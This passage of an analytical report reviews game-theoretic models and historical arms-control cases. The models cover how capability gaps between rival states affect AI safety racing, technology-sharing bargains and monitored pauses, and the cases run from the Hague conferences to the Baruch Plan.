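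An improvement that cut δ0 from 22 to 16 per cent would raise the total risk of disaster from about 4 to about 17 per cent because, although each attempt would be safer, both states would now make attempts they had previously avoided. The thresholds come from the paper, but the total risks are a separate calculation based on its settings.

The leader's behaviour changes at the upper threshold even though the risk of its basic version stays at 5 per cent. Above the threshold, the leader expects both states to be cautious if the follower catches up, so it can wait. This suggests that a leader's willingness to slow down depends partly on how it expects a stronger follower to behave.

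Once the technology is safe enough that both states deploy at every stage, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they accept more danger. Considering only risk compensation, sharing safety research is therefore less likely to backfire between bitter rivals than between moderate ones.

This creates another problem for safety initiatives, beyond those that Bucknall and colleagues identified. Even if shared safety methods gave neither country an advantage, they might lead both to deploy systems they had been holding back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers had refrained from fielding at the time, partly for fear of terrible mistakes. They suggest that it would sometimes be better to delay sharing safety research until it can substantially reduce the danger.

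The example has sudden jumps partly because states in the model can choose from only a few versions. A government with more options might adjust gradually, and risk could then increase less. The example shows that risk compensation is possible, but not how common it is.

### What states know about each other's capabilities

States in *Safety Not Guaranteed* always know who is ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what happens when they might not. In their model, each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The chance that state i beats state j is

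exp(m·ki) / (exp(m·ki) + exp(m·kj))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is a matter of luck. If m is very large, the state with the better performance almost always wins. The winner then deploys the technology, which works with probability s and causes a shared disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity has the same meaning as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations:

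- **Unknown capability:** Neither state knows even its own capability. Neither can tell whether cutting corners would help, and the race is never more dangerous than when capabilities are private.
- **Private capability:** Each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak state concludes that it is probably behind and cuts corners, while a strong one can afford to be careful.
- **Public capability:** Both states know both capabilities, and their choices depend on the gap between them.

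The public case has a simple solution when the race is as decisive as possible. If Δ is the gap in capability, the leader's level of safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, and the follower's is 1 − e times the leader's. With an e of 0.8, the results are:

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
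| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |

The follower is less careful than the leader, whatever the size of the gap between them. In this extreme case, however, the leader always wins, so any disaster comes from the leader's deployment. The follower creates danger by forcing the leader to cut corners to stay ahead.

Learning the true gap can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. Two states compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but if they discover that they are close, both may sacrifice safety because a small improvement could decide the race. In one of the paper's examples, where e is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that.

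The space race illustrates the danger of discovering a close rival. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he sped up the American programme, which launched its first satellite four months later.

Secrecy had a different effect on the race to build long-range missiles. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many they had, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when US officials learned the real numbers, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented a dangerous build-up.

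These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because neither government's spending can be traced to information alone. They also suggest a problem for shared testing of AI systems. If the tests showed that China was much closer than Washington had thought, the United States might speed up. If they showed a wide gap, both countries might relax.

Public rankings reveal part of the capability gap, but developers may have stronger systems that they haven't released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI companies, includes this by making internal capabilities visible only after a delay. A government that trusts the rankings could therefore think the gap is wider or narrower than it is.

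Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can contribute to a disaster. Each state gets less of the benefit from its own caution, so both become less careful. This version is probably closer to frontier AI, since a trailing state could lose control of a dangerous system without taking the lead.

### Whether a close race is more dangerous

The two models can give opposite results for bitter rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a hostile follower may become more careful when it catches up, whereas in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a highly decisive race is most dangerous when the states are level.

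The models disagree mainly because they set up the race differently. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues let states wait and learn, so two evenly matched rivals can both hope to win later with a safer technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a single contest in which waiting brings no benefit and a slightly better performance may decide the outcome. Their model is the better guide if a small lead in AI would bring a lasting advantage, while Stafford and colleagues' model fits better if a state that is a few months behind could still get the same benefits later.

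In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) compare more directly how leaders and followers view a pause. In their model, each state can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning.

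When the states are almost level and catastrophe does not seem bad enough to deter them, both race. With a wider gap, the leader may pause because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The follower may still race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. If catastrophe seems bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does.

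In the Subversion case, the trailing state is less willing to pause than the leader. This result depends on the trailing state having some chance of winning and not fearing catastrophe too much, so it can't be generalised to every trailing state. The 15 per cent figure is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues derive it from expert surveys and acknowledge that such estimates have serious weaknesses.

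### An experiment with people who fell behind

People in a laboratory may not behave as game theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a simulated race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, participants chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

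The data did not support the study's main preregistered hypotheses. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent were not significantly more careful than those who faced 60 per cent. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

In a later, exploratory analysis, participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, though the evidence is fairly weak. When both members of a pair had just played safe, being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices, but the result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead did not have the same restraining effect.

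The opponent's last move predicted participants' choices more reliably. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and more likely to switch to safe development after a safe move. This gives some support to reciprocal commitments. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the person who took it, so the study did not test how people behave when one player's mistake can harm both. Individuals in a short game also do not face the pressures that governments do.

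### What the models leave out

The main models contain two states, although frontier AI involves many companies and governments. Stafford and colleagues also examine three racers and find that their main results still hold. In some cases, a race with two leaders and one follower is safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader. They still treat each racer as a single decision-maker, so their extension cannot show what happens when companies within one country compete with each other as well as with foreign rivals.

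Domestic politics is also largely absent. Emery-Xu and colleagues let governments differ in how much they mind a disaster, and suggest that democracies may mind it more. In that version, a democracy takes more risk against an autocracy than against another democracy. The model does not include elections, lobbying by AI companies or disputes between ministries.

The models' largest omission for the question of cooperation is that states cannot propose a treaty. A state can wait, but it cannot offer to wait on condition that the other side does too. A follower that takes risks in these models may therefore still want an agreement. In the last-chance example, the very hostile state's expected payoff from deploying is −0.45. If a reliable freeze were worth −0.3 to it, it would prefer the freeze to either deploying or losing.

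The state most tempted to cut corners could therefore be among the most willing to agree to such a freeze, but it would have the same reason to gamble as before if it came to believe that the leader was cheating. Determining whether the leader would accept the freeze requires models in which states can sign a deal.

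## Formal models of agreements: when both sides would sign

Two rivals will sign a deal only if each expects to do better under it than in a race, and the deal will last only if both still prefer it. The gap in AI capability between them affects both conditions. Economists and political scientists have modelled several kinds of deal, and they disagree about what size of gap makes one possible.

### Trading technology for restraint

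*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) studies a bargain in which the trailing state stops pursuing one powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

In the model, two states build up basic knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every period. Basic discoveries are also valuable in themselves, and a state benefits twice as much from one that its rival lacks as from one that both have.

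Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the follower stays the same distance behind. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, both race from then on. If both keep to the bargain, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Both also face fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

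A real agreement would need a way to measure discoveries. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. For frontier AI, American companies might give China their methods after a one-year delay.

The bargain gives a trailing state the access that many such states want, but it restrains only that state. The leader keeps working towards the breakthrough, with less pressure to hurry. The bargain is therefore a weaker safety measure than a slowdown that binds both sides.

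### Why paying the follower can fail

A leader could offer the follower money instead of technology, but a single large payment gives the follower no reason to stay out of the race once it has the cash. Regular payments are also a problem, because the leader keeps advancing while the follower stands still, which weakens the follower's threat to resume racing.

Suppose the follower would give up for good once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. At a gap of four, the follower would know that one more discovery by the leader would end its income, so it would do better to start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would expect this and refuse to pay there. The same reasoning then applies at three, two and one, so the states never make the deal.

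Sharing technology avoids the problem because the follower advances along with the leader. The follower could still race if the leader broke the agreement, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep it. But nothing in the agreement restrains the winner after the breakthrough, so it doesn't solve the commitment problem that Patell and Guest describe.

A deal based on payments may still hold if discoveries come slowly, because the follower can then expect a long income even at the last stage. In some versions of the model, payments work where sharing does not. Sharing works better when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

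Stafford and Trager mention a third form of compensation, in which the leader lets the follower use its systems without explaining how they work. This would probably resemble a payment, since the leader could cut off access once the follower had fallen too far behind to respond.

### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

In the model, a follower with almost no chance of winning is the easiest to persuade when basic discoveries are worth little, because it then has no reason to invest in research and drops out even without a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. The effect can also appear when accidents are very harmful, since the leader will then share technology even with a distant follower to stop it from experimenting.

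The result changes when basic discoveries are valuable enough to justify the research on their own. The follower then keeps researching however far behind it is, and the two states can agree only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, the follower has a good chance of winning and refuses to stop. If it is too large, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. In one computed example, they can agree only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. The follower refuses at a gap of one, and the leader refuses at three or more.

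This Goldilocks effect, as Stafford and Trager call it, requires high stakes. When they reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, no gap allows a deal. The follower would give up however large or small the gap, but the leader does not fear a race enough to make concessions to avoid one. Higher stakes make the leader willing to share with followers that are further behind. The general result, according to the public summary of *The IAEA Solution*, is that rivals competing for a large prize can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate and basic discoveries are not too valuable.

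The model measures the gap in discoveries rather than months, so it cannot show whether China's present lag falls within the range where both sides would sign. It is more useful for predicting which side would refuse. A close follower would refuse because it hopes to win. A distant follower may be quite willing to accept an agreement, but the leader is too indifferent to offer one.

The agreement can survive some secrecy. In one extension, the follower can research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It has little reason to do so if transformative AI is far off or accidents would cause large losses, because secret research costs money and an accident would expose it. In another extension, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. This agreement can collapse through bad luck, because a leader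 that has found nothing new for a long time may have nothing left to share, and the follower cannot tell this from cheating. Both versions work only for some values of the model's inputs.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of countries with nuclear weapons could rise sharply within a decade. Nine have them today, although about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager partly credit the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology.

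By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology. Many other states objected to a permanent division between countries with and without the bomb. Several of them could build a bomb within a decade, according to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, and the superpowers particularly wanted their signatures. The two governments revised the draft, and the final text commits its parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

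Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. The superpowers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most of the others accepted because they were not too close. The leaders proposed the limit, while the trailing states demanded the technology and also obtained an undated promise that the nuclear powers would eventually disarm.

The main criticism is that the treaty was never such a bargain. Stafford and Trager cite Swango, who argued in 2014 that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it also shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. They reply that the promise of civilian help was essential to winning over the states that had to give something up. Swango's own account supports this reply, since it describes both non-aligned countries and American allies asking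 for something in return. The reply is more convincing about why other states signed than about what Washington intended. It also leaves open how much the technology mattered compared with American security guarantees.

Another objection is that civilian nuclear assistance can spread weapons. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving it were more likely to seek a bomb. One of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely, although states that didn't want a bomb may have been more willing to join.

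The objection is probably more serious for AI, because the knowledge that makes an AI model commercially useful is largely the knowledge a follower would need to resume the race. In the formal model, this overlap keeps the leader to the agreement, but an American government might see sharing that knowledge as helping a rival.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

A pause that binds both states needs no transfer of technology, but each state has to trust that the other has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a leader and a follower stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. If one advances in secret, the other needs enough time to find out and restart.

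Gan first works out how long a follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. In the simplest version its speed is

a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. As the gap shrinks there is less left to learn, so diffusion fades and the follower has to rely on its own research. If u is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research, the time to catch up, divided by the follower's lag in months, is

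(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion has a u of 4, so it takes about twice as long as its lag to catch up, whereas a follower that learns nothing from the leader takes only as long as its lag.

In the full model, research speeds up as computing power grows and AI systems help with the work. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, which implies that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. The lag and the catch-up time are targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. None of the three figures was measured.

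The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. It shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap stays the same. A deal that also limited new data centres would slow this decline.

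### What monitoring has to achieve and what it may cost

In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then decide whether to comply. Before that payment, each country gets:

- 2.5 if both comply
- 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other does not respond
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

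A country that cheats and gets caught in time ends up in the race, with 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a cheat, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. Compliance is then at least as good as cheating when

m ≥ (1/w) ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383/w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. A 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. But a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection 68 per cent of the time, and a government that wanted protection against this would insist on a much higher chance of detection.

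Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. An agreement is possible only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. With Gan's basic assumptions about cost, the comparison changes as follows:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Gain from cooperating |
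|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost exceeds the gain after month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up. If it costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation is possible only until month 10.9.

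A safety initiative could help sustain a slowdown. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and both sides can check this, cooperation becomes less dangerous and therefore more valuable, which extends the limit on the pause to month 25.5.

A high risk of catastrophe makes a freeze more attractive, but it can also weaken the threat that enforces it, which is that the leader will restart if the follower cheats. When Gan uses the scenario's own estimate that a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let a cheating follower go ahead than restart and join the race. The threat is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

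Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring costs, and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates are therefore only illustrative, and negotiators could not use them to decide how long a pause should last. The monitoring costs cover only money and effort. They leave out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle.

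It is also unclear how much a state would gain by cheating. In Gan's simulation, a follower that broke the agreement would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced stage first. Cheating would therefore benefit the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

### Followers with more chips or worse prospects

Two countries that are both six months behind can differ greatly in their ability to catch up. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied on its own research, it would catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's basic monitoring cost, the two countries could not agree even at the start, but they could at half that cost.

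China probably lies between these cases. In Gan's main example, the follower does its own research with the equivalent of 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. China has about a seventh of the computing power installed in the United States, according to *The Epoch Brief*. If both countries used the same proportion for research, China would fall between two of Gan's other cases. In one, catching up takes 9.1 months and cooperation lasts until month 8; in the other, catching up takes 7.6 months and cooperation lasts until month 2.5. The comparison is rough because neither country reports how it divides its chips, but it suggests that 18.9 months is a high estimate for an agreement with China unless monitoring is cheaper than Gan assumes.

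The leader could cheat too. The main example assumes the follower would have 12 months to respond to a secret American breakout. If that window also shrank as computing power grew, the limit could fall to month 12.4, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask about that assumption.

Weakness can also make a state more tempted to cheat, by lowering what it expects from the race. In the main example, each country gets half of the control over the future in an open race, and cooperation preserves those shares. If the leader's share is 55 per cent instead, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it falls to month 2.9. The limit falls because the follower has less to gain from preserving its position and more to gain from a successful breakout. A shortage of chips makes a follower easier to deter, but the same country may also have poor prospects in the race,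 which have the opposite effect.

### RAND's race between equals

A government may also worry about its rival's next move even when neither side is behind. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries. Each chooses either to proceed at a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. The first to develop artificial general intelligence gets A, the second gets a smaller amount B, and both lose c if either has accelerated.

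If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the expected gain is 2. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 3, neither wants to accelerate first, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. Mutual restraint is then stable once each country trusts the other to hold back, and verification is useful mainly because it gives them that trust.

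Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, with smaller gains along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain if general AI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings larger gains in the meantime. The threat of a permanent race after any violation can help too, as long as each country can detect violations.

The countries in this model have no capability gap, but Abraham and colleagues consider several changes that would matter to a trailing state. If a follower could easily copy most of the leader's work, B would be close to A and the countries would have less reason to race. If the two governments judged the danger differently, an agreement might be impossible. In the example above, a leader that estimated c at 3 would hold back with a partner it trusted, but a follower that estimated c at 1 would accelerate anyway.

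A simple extension, which is not in the RAND report, suggests that the effect of a gap may depend on how much accelerating would improve the follower's odds. Suppose a distant follower could raise its chance of winning from 10 to 15 per cent by accelerating alone. With the same A and B, it would gain 0.4, so even a c of 1 would deter it. A close follower that could raise its chance from 40 to 60 per cent would gain 1.6, so it would accelerate despite a c of 1.

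The RAND model also includes a milder slowdown than Gan's, in which both countries keep developing AI at the baseline pace and each keeps its chance of winning. A close follower that would reject a freeze might therefore accept a limit on pace that binds both countries.

The model probably understates the case for holding back alone. The cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so in the model a country adds no danger by joining a rival that is already racing. If a second racer made catastrophe more likely, the country might do better to hold back.

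### When the leader waits for the follower

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two profit-seeking firms, though according to a footnote, the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm can change its development speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the most capable system gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

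Only the most capable system creates risk, so a follower can race to catch up without adding any danger. In the cooperative outcome, the follower does this while the leader slows to the speed of safety research, or pauses if it is already ahead of safety. Once the follower catches up, both advance no faster than safety allows.

Waiting means giving up the lead, so the leader waits only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one example, the leader starts with a capability of 0.20 and the follower with 0.10. If the leader expects the follower to keep racing instead, it races at once, because racing is worth 0.345 and waiting is worth 0.340. The leader also races on and keeps its lead if safety is too far behind, because it would lose too much growth by waiting while the risk continues.

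The level of risk determines which outcomes are stable. When risk is low, neither firm holds back permanently. When it is moderate, both racing and restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, restraint can last but a permanent race by both cannot. Faster safety research and more patience favour restraint.

In the model, a delay before a rival can see new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain at moderate levels of risk. A firm can use the delay to build a lead, and if the delay is long enough, the temptation to do so is too strong for restraint to last. This result supports letting outside evaluators examine systems before release.

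The firms care only about their own profits, and restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else. A government would count more of that harm, but it might also see a rival catching up as a threat to national security, which is a larger loss than a fall in profits. It is therefore uncertain whether states would find this kind of cooperation easier than firms do.

### Which gap favours an agreement

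The models favour different gaps mainly because they describe different deals.

| Model | What happens to the gap under cooperation | Gap that favours cooperation | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | It stays the same because the leader shares older discoveries | At high stakes, a middling one | The leader shares only to avoid a race it might lose or an accident |
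| Gan | It stays the same because both pause | One that the follower would need a long time to close | A breakout succeeds if the follower passes the paused leader before it responds |
| Abraham and colleagues | There is no gap | None | The countries are identical |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The leader lets the follower close it | None for lasting restraint, which begins when the firms are level | Only the most capable system creates danger |

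In both Gan's model and Stafford and Trager's, the follower stays behind, but only Stafford and Trager find that the gap can be too wide for an agreement. In Gan's main example, the leader gains 1.5 from cooperation however far ahead it is, so its incentive to cooperate never weakens. If that gain shrank as the lead grew, which seems likely for a government confident of winning, a leader far ahead would have plenty of time to respond but little reason to sign.

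The disagreement with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depends on whether a trailing state's systems are dangerous. If they are harmless until they reach the frontier, the leader can safely let the follower catch up. In Gan's model, the follower's systems carry their own risk, and in Stafford and Trager's model, the follower's research can cause accidents. These assumptions fit frontier AI better once the leader's systems have become dangerous, because a follower half a year behind will soon have similar systems.

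The gap may also affect the terms of an agreement. Finke suggests that a leading state concerned about AI risk could use a larger lead to insist on tying the end of the limits closely to the danger, even if that were harder to verify. With a smaller lead, a fixed end date that everyone can check becomes more attractive.

The models are better evidence about accepting and keeping agreements than about proposing them. In Gan's model, the leader makes the offer because the rules of the game require it, and in the other models the players come to cooperate without anyone opening negotiations. A trailing state that is willing to sign an agreement might still not propose one for fear of looking weak.

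## When weaker states proposed arms limits: the historical record

Several weaker states have proposed arms limits, even though a government may worry that doing so will make it look unable to keep up. Stronger states have also proposed them, sometimes to protect a lead. The significance of each case depends on who made the proposal, whether that state was ahead of or behind its rival, what it wanted to limit and how the rival responded.

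### Russia's call for the first Hague conference

In February 1898 Russia's war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, briefed Tsar Nicholas II on new French and German field guns. Older guns jumped backwards with every shot, so the crew had to aim again. Stevenson (2018) explains in *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914* that the French had found a way to absorb the recoil, and that their prototypes fired up to 22 rounds a minute. The new German gun lacked this mechanism but still fired five to nine, while Russia's guns fired about one.

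Russia and its rival Austria-Hungary were both behind in artillery. Kuropatkin estimated that new guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles, when the navy and a build-up in East Asia were already straining the budget. Austria-Hungary would need about 100 million. He therefore suggested that the two countries agree not to renew their artillery for ten years and to ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute, which would have saved both of them money.

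The foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, turned this into a much broader and vaguer proposal. He expected a pact between two states to leave both at a disadvantage against the others. He also thought that it was almost impossible to stop an invention from spreading, and that limits on soldiers and military budgets would be easier to monitor.

Those limits would have suited Russia. According to figures from an official Russian newspaper, reprinted in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, Russia had more than a million soldiers in peacetime and Germany had 585,000, but Russia spent about 770 francs a year on each soldier, compared with Germany's 1,160. Freezing troop numbers would have preserved Russia's advantage in size, and a freeze on new weapons would have stopped its rivals from extending their lead in weaponry.

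In August 1898 Russia invited the other powers to a conference, and in January it circulated a programme that included both kinds of freeze. In *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, Hawkins (1986) points out that Russia wanted to stop the growth of armaments, not to reduce them or upset the balance of power. The programme would have banned new firearms in general, but it set no specific limit on quick-firing field guns. The Russian War Ministry had decided in the summer of 1898 that it needed such guns, partly because it wrongly believed Germany had them.

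The other powers were suspicious of Russia's proposal. *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy* (Hucker, 2015) reports that Kaiser Wilhelm II saw it as a way to relieve the strain on resources that kept Russia from matching its rivals. Britain's War Office wanted to be sure that the talks were not a ruse to weaken the Royal Navy. The American secretary of state, William Day, replied in *Mr. Day to Mr. Hitchcock* that the war with Spain made reductions impracticable, and that American forces were in any case far smaller than Europe's.

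At the conference, Germany opposed arms limits in public, and the Austro-Hungarian, British, American and French delegations privately agreed with it. French commanders had feared that their ally would take away the advantage of their new gun. The conference created a court of arbitration, but on armaments it only invited governments to study the question.

Austria-Hungary's reaction is the most surprising, because being behind did not make it willing to accept a limit that would probably have helped it. The Spectator observed in January 1899 that the Austrians would benefit more than anyone from a freeze, yet their newspapers called it impractical. By 1914 Russia had finished switching to quick-firing guns, while Austria-Hungary's switch was still very inadequate.

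Historians still disagree about Russia's motives. In a 1974 article, Dan Morrill traced the conference to the artillery problem, and *New Light on the Peace Conference* (Wairarapa Age, 1907) had given much the same explanation while the main participants were alive. But Nicholas had also been reading Ivan Bloch, who argued that modern war had become too destructive for anyone to win, and the Foreign Ministry hoped a peaceful reputation would make it easier to expand in East Asia. Nikolaev and Pavlova take a more favourable view, crediting Russian diplomacy with a special role in developing international law.

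Kuropatkin's papers are good evidence of how the idea began, but they cannot show which consideration persuaded the Tsar. Russia's next actions suggest that its commitment to arms limits was weak. The Russian historian Istyagin concludes that the government had already gained politically from proposing its disarmament plan, and repudiated the plan at the conference after the other powers resisted. The Tsar came to agree that Russia must not appear unable to compete in weapons.

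### Britain and Russia change places in 1907

Before the second Hague conference met, Russia had lost a war with Japan and survived a revolution. It was weaker than in 1898 but less interested in limits. Istyagin finds that the government and the Tsar personally now opposed any limit on armaments. The New Zealand Herald's *The Hague Conference* (1907) reported in March that Russian officials were organising opposition to a British proposal. A freeze would have prevented Russia from rebuilding its fleet.

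Britain, the leading naval power, now wanted to discuss limits, but Germany, which was building up its fleet, did not. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) reported that the German chancellor told parliament his government had been unable to find a suitable formula. The conference passed another non-binding resolution.

*The Second Hague Peace Conference* (Keefer, 2016) shows that British officials used humanitarian arguments to cover strategic aims. One naval adviser, Captain Ottley, suggested banning torpedo attacks at night, ostensibly to prevent accidents like the one in 1904, when Russian warships fired on British fishing boats. He noted that Britain had more submarines than Germany, and that submarines could attack by day while torpedo boats could not.

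Britain also supported renewing an earlier ban on dropping explosives from the air. Germany led in airships and France in aeroplanes, and neither signed. Britain was therefore trying to preserve its lead at sea while restraining its rivals in the air, where it was behind. Britain's overall rank would not have predicted both positions.

### The Washington naval limits

The most successful proposal of the period came from the country with the greatest capacity to build warships. President Wilson had proposed building more than fifty major warships, with which the American fleet would have surpassed Britain's, according to the US Navy. Voters rejected his agenda, and his successor, Warren Harding, saw that arms limitation would be popular.

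In November 1921 Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt in the construction of capital ships, the largest warships. The countries would scrap those they were building, and the American, British and Japanese fleets would be in the ratio 10:10:6. According to 1914-1918-online, these figures became the standard for the rest of the negotiations. Hughes was offering to destroy about thirty American ships, so he was offering to give up more than Russia had in 1898.

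Japan wanted a fleet at least 70 per cent as large as the American one. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as large as the defending one. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, just under that ratio. If Japan had 60 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as large.

Japan still accepted 60 per cent, in return for the limits on Pacific fortifications. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives two reasons. Moderates at home feared the cost of a race, and the head of the delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet. Without a treaty, the United States could have built far more than Japan could afford. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if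 he held firm.

Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the lower ratio. By the early 1930s Japan had seized Manchuria, and its navy was demanding an equal ratio. In December 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Japan had accepted the lower ratio when it expected to fall further behind in an arms race, and rejected it once its leaders were willing to pay for one.

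### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. Inspectors would have access to each country, and no state could veto its own punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

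Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations on its own territory, and the Security Council veto would remain. Talks on controls would continue alongside the ban. Only the United States had bombs at the time, so the destruction requirement would have affected it alone.

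Each plan required the other side to make concessions first. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its nuclear programme while the Americans still had the bomb. Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet programme had stopped. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

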